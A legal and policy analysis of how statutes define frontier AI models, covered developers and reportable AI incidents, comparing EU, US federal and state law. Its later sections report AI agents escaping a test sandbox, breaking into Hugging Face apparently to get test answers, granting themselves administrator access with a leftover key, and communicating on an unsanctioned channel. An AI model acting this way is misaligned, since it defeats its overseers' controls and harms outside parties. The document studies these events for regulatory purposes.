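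Congress must give an agency more guidance when the agency's decision affects more of the economy. In a 2001 case about air pollution, the Supreme Court said that Congress need not give any direction on how to define "country elevators", a type of grain store exempt from one set of rules, but must give substantial guidance for standards that affect the whole economy. A definition of frontier AI falls between the two because it covers few companies, but they are very large and the economy increasingly depends on their products.

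### Express and implied power

For a US agency, the greater danger is that a court will decide Congress never gave it the power to update the definition. Since *Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, an agency's reading counts only as far as it persuades the court. Where a statute expressly tells the agency to define a term, the court instead checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that power and reasoned properly.

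*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute over electric motors. An energy efficiency statute directs the Department of Energy to set standards and testing requirements for "small electric motors", but its definition of the term leaves some cases unclear. In 2010 the department issued its own definition, covering motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which at the time was enough for the department to win.

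The department would probably have a harder time today. Congress told it to regulate small motors but never expressly told it to define them, so a court might find no delegation. The court would then choose whichever of the two definitions better fitted the statute. If Congress had written "small electric motors, as defined by the Secretary", as it did with pests, *Loper Bright* would have changed much less.

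The same problem could arise with frontier AI. The early version of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If Congress copied that clause, an agency might publish each year the amount of compute needed to match that performance. But unless the statute required the agency to publish this figure, a developer could challenge it, and the agency might hesitate to publish it at all.

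An express power to update a definition can also be too narrow. An agency that may update a compute threshold may not be able to use any measure other than compute. The Commission has the same difficulty under the AI Act. Congress could instead delegate very broadly, but this increases the risk under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The doctrine requires an agency to have "clear congressional authorization" to decide a matter of great economic or political significance.

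The Court returned to the major questions doctrine in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency statute that allows a president to "regulate" imports. The Court ruled against the tariffs six to three. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the doctrine, and the other three relied on an ordinary reading of the statute. The case shows that a broad verb may give a president little power when the stakes are high, but it left the doctrine's reach uncertain because no majority relied on it.

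*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets the Commerce Department define frontier models by a "set of technical conditions", the phrase in Executive Order 14110. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then switches to a capability threshold after a new kind of AI needs very little compute. The paper warns that a court might reject the switch under the major questions doctrine. That is possible, though "technical conditions" fairly plainly includes test results. The duties attached to the definition probably matter more than this wording, because a court is much less likely to see a major question in a rule that makes a few companies file reports than in one that decides which models they may sell. Congress could also reduce the risk by naming compute, test results and other measures in the statute, so that a later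 switch between them would not look like a new power.

### Fair notice

Even a properly delegated definition can fail if companies cannot tell what it covers. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a court can refuse to enforce a law that is too vague for people to understand or that invites arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply this rule most strictly to criminal laws. They tolerate more vagueness in business regulation with civil penalties, partly because companies can take legal advice and ask the regulator.

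The Federal Trade Commission sued the Wyndham hotel group over poor data security after hackers had broken into its systems three times. It sued under a statute that prohibits "unfair" practices and does not mention computers. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what level of security the law required, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2015 because it could have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unfair, especially after repeated attacks. A court might therefore enforce a phrase such as "highly capable model" in a civil case against the developer of the world's leading model, but the developer of a borderline model would have a stronger defence.

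Under the reasoning of a 2012 US Supreme Court decision, a regulator that lowered a compute threshold could not penalise a developer for failing to meet the new duties before the change. In that case, the Court set aside the FCC's findings against two television networks over brief nudity and swearing because the FCC had tightened its policy after the broadcasts. The regulator could still apply the new duties to an existing model after the change, if the statute allowed this and the developer had time to comply.

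The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 would be most vulnerable to legal challenge if Congress attached penalties to it. Federal law generally protects a person from a rule that an agency should have published but did not, unless the person had "actual and timely notice" of its terms. The government might give that notice by showing the benchmark privately to developers with security clearance. A developer that learned only the result of the test would have a strong argument that it never received notice of the terms.

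### Why California's agency only advises

California's constitution allowed the legislature to delegate the definition of frontier models. The state's courts permit delegation if the legislature settles the fundamental policy and gives adequate direction for carrying it out. SB 53 could have met that test fairly easily, since it already tells the Department of Technology what the definitions should cover and what to consider. A July 2025 version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The final version replaced that power with annual advice.

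In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) predicted that California's AI bills would probably omit a way to update their definitions unless somebody championed one. They list three worries that stand in the way: sudden changes may disrupt companies' plans, an agency may extend the law far beyond its purpose, and a state agency may lack the expertise. These worries plausibly explain the change to SB 53. The third applies especially to the Department of Technology, which mainly runs the state's own computer systems. The final SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds, though Arnold and Bernardo wrongly say it had no updating mechanism beyond an inflation adjustment.

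California law is also fairly permissive about outside standards. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's supreme court upheld a proposal to tie firefighters' pay in Alhambra to pay in Los Angeles, including future changes. The court reasoned that Los Angeles's own interest in keeping wages reasonable served as a safeguard. The legislature could probably tie SB 53 to a future federal definition in the same way. A benchmark run by AI companies would be harder to defend, because those companies would be setting their own legal duties. California agencies have less freedom than the legislature, because their regulations must identify an outside document by date and do not follow later editions. Courts in many other states treat a statute that automatically adopts future editions of a private standard as an unlawful delegation.

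New York is stricter about implied powers. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), its highest court struck down a health council's ban on smoking in many indoor places, partly because the council had made its own policy on a question that legislators had repeatedly failed to settle. In 2014 the court used the same reasoning to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. The new office under the RAISE Act would face this precedent if it tried to change the 10^26 threshold through its general rulemaking power. The legislature chose that number in 2026 and asked the office only for recommendations.

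### Comparing the clocks

A definition has to keep pace with new model releases. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, a UK government institute had tested Mythos 5 by July, and Mythos 5.2 came out in November, so one developer produced a new version about every three and a half months.

Ordinary US rulemaking is far slower. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite internal estimates that an average rule takes 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. White House review of significant rules typically takes up several months of that time, and a finished rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

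An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", when following them would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait for new limits on the sale of AI chips to China. The Agriculture Department relied on the exception for decades to issue weekly limits on crop sales, because it could not predict the weather and the market a month ahead. An AI regulator could make a similar argument about a sudden advance in capabilities, but hardly about a threshold known for two years to be out of date. Congress can remove the uncertainty over whether the exception applies by authorising interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them.

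The table assumes that an EU delegated act would take about eight and a half months to draft and adopt, as long as the technical descriptions under the Cyber Resilience Act took. The last column assumes a new version every three and a half months.

| Procedure | Basis | Time | New versions meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Drafting and adoption, then three to six months for objections | 12 to 15 months | 3 to 4 |
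| US notice and comment | Averages at two federal agencies | 1.5 to 3.5 years | 5 to 12 |
| US emergency rule | Good cause, once the agency has a text | Days or weeks | 0 or 1 |
| EU statute, fast | Digital Omnibus on AI, proposal to entry into force | 8 months | 2 |
| EU statute, slow | Original AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 11 |
| New York statute | RAISE Act, signature to signed amendment | 3 months | 1 |

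Surprisingly, the EU legislature has moved faster than a delegated act probably would. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council voted on 29 June and the law was signed on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July. The Commission's review of the compute threshold, a priority since February, had produced no delegated act by December.

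Legislators had a deadline for the Omnibus because they wanted to postpone the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems before those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. New York's amendment was quick because the governor and the legislature had agreed to it before she signed the original Act. No comparable date forces anyone to revise the compute threshold. A short procedure helps little if nobody starts it, and CIRCIA's history shows that an agency may miss even a statutory deadline if it faces no consequences for doing so.

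### The case for going slowly

Slow procedures give companies notice. Developers plan large training runs many months ahead, and lowering the threshold halfway through a run could add duties they had not budgeted for. Public comments also give the regulator information it lacks, such as how developers count their operations. Slow procedures also give opponents time to organise, which protects against a regulator acting on a passing alarm or the wishes of one company.

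The legitimacy argument is strongest in the EU. Parliament can reject a delegated act but cannot amend it, so members who want a threshold of 3 × 10^25 have to accept or reject the Commission's 10^26. In the US, Congress may have no say in a new agency definition unless it passes a statute to overturn it.

Arnold and Bernardo nevertheless call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They propose limiting the regulator's powers rather than slowing it down. Reviews would happen at predictable times and follow set criteria. A purpose clause would confine any update to, for example, the most advanced models in at least one domain, so that an agency could not apply a law on extreme risks to ordinary chatbots. The clause would also help defend the delegation in court, since it supplies the guidance that the nondelegation doctrine and Article 290 both require.

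This is a good answer to the fear of overreach, but it does less to ensure that people get notice of changes. Companies need time to prepare for a change that adds duties, but little warning of one that removes them. The public has more need of warning when duties are removed, because a higher threshold can end the testing of models that people already use. Those people rarely follow a regulator's consultations, whereas developers have staff who do. A fast change is easiest to justify when a particular model turns out to be dangerous, and in that case the Commission can designate the model without changing the general threshold. California and New York would each need a new statute to cover a single dangerous model below 10^26 operations.

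## Would it be easier to define the developer than the model?

NIS2 covers organisations according to their sector and size, so nobody has to decide which computers are advanced. CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA also starts from the organisation. Every drafter of a frontier AI law has faced the problem of deciding which models are advanced. Such a law could instead describe AI loosely and put the duties on the few companies that spend the most on developing it or earn the most from doing so.

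### The Carnegie proposal

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that coverage should depend on the company, not on its models or on how customers use them.

Their first complaint about model-based rules is that training compute poorly predicts a model's ability. In the month that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold.

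They also expect compute to become harder to count. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does its training ever end? If a covered model produces a more efficient design, does a small model built on that design count too? A regulator could answer each question, but two states might answer differently, and the same model would then be covered in only one of them.

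A law based on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them, and the public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

The paper's main example of a use-based rule is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on AI in decisions about jobs, credit and other services. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write a risk management plan, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. That is mostly a criticism of one loosely drafted bill. The paper also makes the more general objection that customers who use a model can do little about it if it learned during training to deceive people.

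Some risks come from what a developer does rather than from any single model. A developer might let a rival government steal a secret training method, hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug usually stays the same once it leaves the factory. US law therefore often regulates banks as institutions and drugs as individual products. AI developers keep changing products that people already use, so the comparison with banks seems fair.

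### The $1 billion trigger

The paper offers sample statutory wording, with figures that it calls illustrative. The wording has two parts:

- "Covered artificial intelligence research and development" is any activity intended to develop or train advanced AI models on extensive, diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim of making them capable of a wide range of intellectual tasks and of roughly human reasoning or adaptability.
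- A "covered frontier developer" is a person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on such work in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend more than that in the current one.

The first part is vague, and lawyers could argue for years about "advanced" or "typical human cognition" if those words alone decided who was covered. The vagueness would rarely matter with the spending test attached, because a company that spends $1 billion on AI generally knows whether it is trying to build general-purpose models. A developer can also apply the spending test to its budget before it has designed a model, which it could not do with a test of capabilities.

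Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need revising less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. They think legislators will find spending easier to follow than training methods. A high threshold would also spare start-ups and let the government concentrate its few experts on the five to ten US firms that matter most.

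Defining the developer would also simplify some duties. A law that requires a report on each "new model" has to define when a modified model becomes new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new ability in the models it is training, storing or running, and report separately when it makes a decision likely to increase their capabilities substantially.

### Adding money to a compute test

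Legislators have so far combined financial tests with compute thresholds. SB 53's revenue test, for instance, applies only to developers that have passed the compute threshold. A company could spend $5 billion a year on models that each take 9 × 10^25 operations and have no duties under that law, while the Carnegie wording would cover it.

Revenue is easier to check than spending on AI research, because the engineers and chips used for research may also serve ordinary products. But a revenue test misses a laboratory that develops frontier AI for years without selling anything.

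The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that members of Congress released in June 2026, shows how a definition of the developer can miss a company that trains a frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that even a basic "frontier developer" needed more than $50 million in revenue, which the state laws do not require. A company with no products could have trained the world's largest model without having any of the draft's frontier duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was reportedly worth $32 billion and had published almost nothing about its work.

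The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which two sponsors of the draft introduced with others in July, has three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. It must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, whatever its revenue.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
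- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. It must also retain a licensed outside body for continuing assessment.

The Canary Institute's post estimates that about five companies are in the top tier. The loophole is only partly fixed, contrary to the post's claim, because the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or undergo an audit.

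A policy framework published in June (Anthropic, 2026) combines a compute threshold with a financial test. It would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because the financial test excludes small developers, the compute threshold can be ten times lower than in the American laws without burdening those developers. The lower threshold is also more likely to cover an efficient model such as GPT-5. Allowing a lower compute threshold is probably the best use of a financial test in a combined definition.

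Congress has been slow to act on AI bills in general. By mid-September, none of the 11 bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Objections to regulating by company

Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic thresholds based on the developer, because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, and note that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by measures such as headcount. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this. They write that if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, rules for the largest developers might not be adequate, though those rules would still be needed for new risks that appear at the frontier first. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on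 regulating everybody else. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which would help but would not put any duty on small developers.

Bommasani and colleagues also worry that company-wide figures would cover huge firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. This is a good objection to using total revenue alone, but a much weaker one to the Carnegie wording, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI. A carmaker that spent $2 billion on self-driving software would probably not qualify, since that software does not perform a wide range of intellectual tasks.

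Open-weight models are hard to control through duties on the developer, because the developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights. A rule for developers can still require tests before publication, when the company can decide not to publish. To deal with what happens afterwards, a law would also need to place duties on other organisations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 would have placed obligations on companies that supply computing power, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers.

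A developer might also divide its research among several companies that each spend $900 million, to stay under a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look past such arrangements in labour, bankruptcy and banking law. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act combines the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, and counts spending regardless of how accountants record it.

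The details of the definition still matter. The bill defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, which is presumably a drafting error. The bill also might not count free computing power from an investor, because it counts "amounts paid or incurred". And because it counts spending on security and evaluation, a developer spending just under $1 billion would have a small incentive to cut its safety testing.

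Outsiders cannot easily check a private company's research budget. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them, as experience with an earlier New York policy on AI suggests. Requiring companies to register once their spending passes a much lower threshold would give the regulator a list of companies to check.

### Money thresholds age too

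Inflation is the smallest problem. At 3% a year, a $500 million threshold loses about 14% of its real value in five years, and Anthropic's proposal would adjust its revenue figure automatically. Industry growth matters more. A company that doubles its AI spending every year goes from $125 million to $1 billion in three years, even if it stays equally far behind the leaders. Doubling is still slower than the 4.6-fold yearly growth in the largest training runs. This somewhat supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's expectation that a spending threshold would last longer, though they offer no figures for it.

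A financial test also shares the main limit of a rising compute threshold. It suits a law about the frontier better than one about a specific danger, because companies far below the financial threshold may eventually be able to afford to build a model that poses that danger.

The choice of figure is also somewhat arbitrary. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with one of $100 million a year in training spending. The FRONTIER Act's spending tests average about $333 million a year for its middle tier and about $3.3 billion for its top tier. The Carnegie and Anthropic figures are both $1 billion. These tests count somewhat different costs, but the highest threshold is more than 30 times the lowest.

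The FRONTIER Act would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The official would review the thresholds at least every two years and make any increase by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice. The official would also have to choose the level that best covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. If efficiency made smaller training runs dangerous, following that instruction would require a lower threshold, which the official could not set.

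Defining the developer fits the sponsors' aims better than it fits the risk. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. The Canary Institute wants the sponsors to let the official lower the compute threshold.

### Three developers

Three imaginary developers show how the definitions differ.

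- A large laboratory has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It earns $20 billion a year and spends $15 billion a year on AI research, much of it on training.
- A small company has distilled a leading model with 9 × 10^24 operations. It earns $10 million a year and spends $30 million.
- A Chinese company publishes the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. It spends $1.2 billion a year and earns $100 million, almost none of it in the US or the EU.

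| Definition | Large laboratory | Small distiller | Chinese open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie sample wording | Covered | Not covered | Covered, if the law reaches foreign companies |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Covered, with the heavier duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered, in the top tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Not covered | Covered, if the law reaches foreign companies |
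| ARI's blueprint | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Presumed covered | Only if its model matches the leaders or the Commission designates it | Presumed covered |

Every definition covers the large laboratories, so the benefit of regulating the company is in the duties the law can impose. A company-wide rule can cover a laboratory's small models, its internal use of AI and its protection against theft without anyone having to decide where one model ends and the next begins. A legislature could get much of this benefit while keeping a compute trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an intermediate step, that training a single model with more than 10^26 operations could bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law.

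None of the American definitions cover a small company that distils another company's model. A regulator could still address some of the risk through the original model's developer, since Anthropic's proposal would require large developers to monitor for unauthorised distillation. That would not help if the small company had permission or started from an open-weight model.

The two definitions that use $1 billion in spending cover the Chinese developer despite its low revenue, but neither would cover a developer that spent $800 million. The FRONTIER Act would cover it if its next model passed 10^26 operations, though perhaps only in the lowest tier. The bill counts spending "in interstate or foreign commerce", and in US law foreign commerce usually means trade between the United States and other countries, so the company's spending on salaries and electricity inside China might not count.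 Enforcement would be difficult under any of these definitions because the company may have no American assets from which to collect a fine, and users can download its model from anywhere.

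## Do cybersecurity's incident definitions fit AI incidents?

A definition of an incident can be technology-neutral and still fairly precise because it describes effects, such as a death or a power cut, that are easy to recognise whatever caused them. Legislators have more trouble describing an advanced AI model. Nobody has to apply an incident definition before a training run, so the first of the five tests, whether a developer can know in advance that it is covered, matters much less.

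Defining incidents by their effects has two drawbacks. The definition applies only after the effects occur, and somebody has to trace them to a cause. In cybersecurity, the organisation that reports an incident is usually the victim and can see the damage in its own systems. But harm from an AI model often falls on people with no connection to the developer, and the developer may learn that its model was involved only after others do.

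### "Serious incidents" in the EU

A "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system with at least one of these direct or indirect results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
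- serious harm to property or the environment.

Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) draws only a loose line between an incident and a malfunction, so harm from a system that works as its maker intended can apparently count as an incident. An indirect link between the system and the harm is also enough. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the example of a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient only after somebody bases a clinical decision on it.

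The Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the deadlines as 15 days normally, 10 days after a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days.

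The numbers for these developers are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary document that OpenAI, Anthropic and many other developers have signed. The time runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights;
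- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for the other kinds of serious harm.

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the two shortest deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers must follow the first report with updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them. This partly solves the problem of harm that developers cannot see for themselves.

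The five-day category does not match anything on the Act's list. A cyberattack on another company is a serious incident under the Act only if it leads to one of the four results, so the Code's category either rests on the assumption that a serious breach will do so or goes beyond the law. This matters because the Code is voluntary, although the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

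The Commission cannot change the AI Act's definition of a serious incident by delegated act. It can help revise the more detailed guidance, but that guidance is in a code that developers may decline to sign. NIS2 is stronger here because the Commission's numerical thresholds for significant incidents are binding.

### "Critical safety incidents" in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

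1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

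A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

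These definitions leave out some very serious events. If a foreign spy agency stole the weights of the world's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. If a model helped a terrorist release a pathogen that killed 40 people, the attack would probably not count either, because it is too small for the second category and nobody lost control of the model. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

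The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy the four categories almost word for word. The governor signed the Illinois Act on 6 July 2026, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

The deadlines differ more than the definitions. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines, or learns enough to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline with a reasonable-belief standard, as CIRCIA does. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

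None of the three laws lets an agency rewrite the definition of an incident. California's yearly review of definitions does not include this one, although new kinds of AI failure are likely to appear at least as quickly as larger training runs. New York's office could perhaps use its power to add reporting requirements to ask about events that the definition misses, but a developer could object that the legislature had already decided which incidents to cover.

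### What confidentiality, integrity and availability miss

Cybersecurity law defines an incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. This definition covers the theft of model weights better than the state AI definition does, because the weights lose their confidentiality as soon as a thief copies them. It also covers sabotage, such as an intruder secretly altering a model's training data. But it misses, or only awkwardly covers, four kinds of AI event.

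A model can deceive its developer without damaging any file or interrupting any service. One could call this a loss of integrity in the monitoring system, but only if the model tampered with that system. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested has not altered any system. The state laws were right to give deception its own category, which is the only one of the four that requires no harm.

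The second kind is a dangerous ability that a developer finds in testing. No safeguard has failed, and the test has worked as intended. None of the AI laws treats the discovery as an incident, and there is a good argument that they should not, because a definition based on effects does not fit a discovery that has had none. Regular reporting suits such discoveries better, and SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

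An AI system can also cause harm while working as built. When a chatbot gives a user accurate instructions for a weapon, nobody has broken into anything and no data are lost. The EU's definition covers the resulting deaths, while the state laws generally cover them only if there are mass casualties or somebody has lost control of the model.

The fourth kind is near misses, which NIS2 at least defines but CIRCIA excludes. *AI Act incident notification* points out that the EU's AI Act is inconsistent about them. Its recitals include "reasonably foreseeable" effects in systemic risk, but its definition of a serious incident leaves out harm that could have happened but didn't. The OECD has a separate term for such events, "serious AI hazard".

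### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the AI agents to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already given to selected partners, and an unreleased research model. OpenAI's investigation found that the unreleased model was the main driver of the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and the known financial loss was small. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

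Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force. Its first three categories require injury or mass damage, so whether OpenAI had to report depends on the fourth. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through the parts of that category and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

- **Deception.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which may count. But they may simply have used every available means, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
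- **The exception for evaluations.** OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception probably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation.
- **Increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this part is the hardest to meet, because the intrusion was so far from mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

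They may be too pessimistic about the last part. The event has to demonstrate a greater risk, but it doesn't have to come close to a catastrophe. The law's list of catastrophic events includes an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control, and this case involved both. The evidence of deception also grew in August, when METR published an investigation that found about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. That is evidence that they subverted controls, though using an unsanctioned channel is not necessarily deceptive.

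The duty also depends on whether either model had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the research model was still in training and below that threshold, it may not have been a "frontier model", even though its developer already counted as a frontier developer.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer may need a full investigation to find out whether it has to report, when the purpose of a report is to tell the government that there is something to investigate. This seems right, because it is harder to judge within days whether the terms "deceptive" and "materially increased" apply than whether a model broke into somebody else's computers.

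It is doubtful that the incident meets the EU's definition, because it caused no death or lasting disruption of infrastructure, and its harm to property was probably not serious. Taking personal data could arguably count as a breach of rights, but in July it was unclear whether the agents had taken any customer or partner data. The Code's five-day category fits much better, since this was a cyberattack by a signatory's models.

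The event was an ordinary cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, so the cybersecurity definitions fit it easily. However, they put the duty to report on the victim. Hugging Face could report that an intruder had entered its systems, but at first it did not know whose agents were responsible or why they had escaped. OpenAI was arguably a victim too, since the agents had moved through its research network without permission.

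The table counts OpenAI's deadlines from 21 July, the latest day on which it could have learned of its models' role.

| Rule | Was the intrusion reportable? | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Doubtful, without clearer evidence of serious harm | OpenAI, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI, to the AI Office | 5 days: 26 July |
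| California SB 53 | Arguably not | OpenAI, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days: 5 August |
| New York and Illinois laws | Same as California, but neither was in force | OpenAI, to the state agency; in Illinois, also to the attorney general | 72 hours: 24 July |
| NIS2 | Yes, if Hugging Face is a covered provider and the access could have caused severe disruption | Hugging Face, to its national authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
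| CIRCIA, 2024 proposal | Yes, if Hugging Face is covered and the loss of confidentiality was substantial, but no rule was in force | Hugging Face, to CISA | 72 hours |

OpenAI told the public anyway, and a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Voluntary disclosure worked reasonably well this time, but Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent had attacked it. A developer whose agents had broken out without anyone else noticing would have had much less reason to disclose it.

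### The warnings before the intrusion

The near misses may have been more useful to report than the intrusion. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Axios describes a separate test in which another internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. Neither event would clearly have met any of the AI definitions, because nobody outside the company was harmed.

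Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm. They would also include unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or that show safety measures have failed. They argue that a law can define incidents broadly when the reporting duty is light, and the states require little more than a date and a short description. An agency would refine the definition by regulation, because an unexpected type of event may become familiar within a year.

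A duty to report every attempt at cheating could overwhelm a small state office with reports, since METR had already found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Companies raised a similar objection to CISA's rule. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports that combine minor events, with fast deadlines only for the most severe. This would work for routine cheating, but somebody would still have to decide which escapes are minor, and in June OpenAI might have classified its early warnings as minor.

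### Does the EU's research exemption cover the test?

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that some lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applied to OpenAI's test at all. The Act excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The unreleased model did most of the work during a test, so on this argument OpenAI had no duty to report, however much damage the model did.

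There are three replies, of uneven strength.

The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI had planned a closed test, so the fact that the agents reached the real world is only a weak argument against applying the exclusion.

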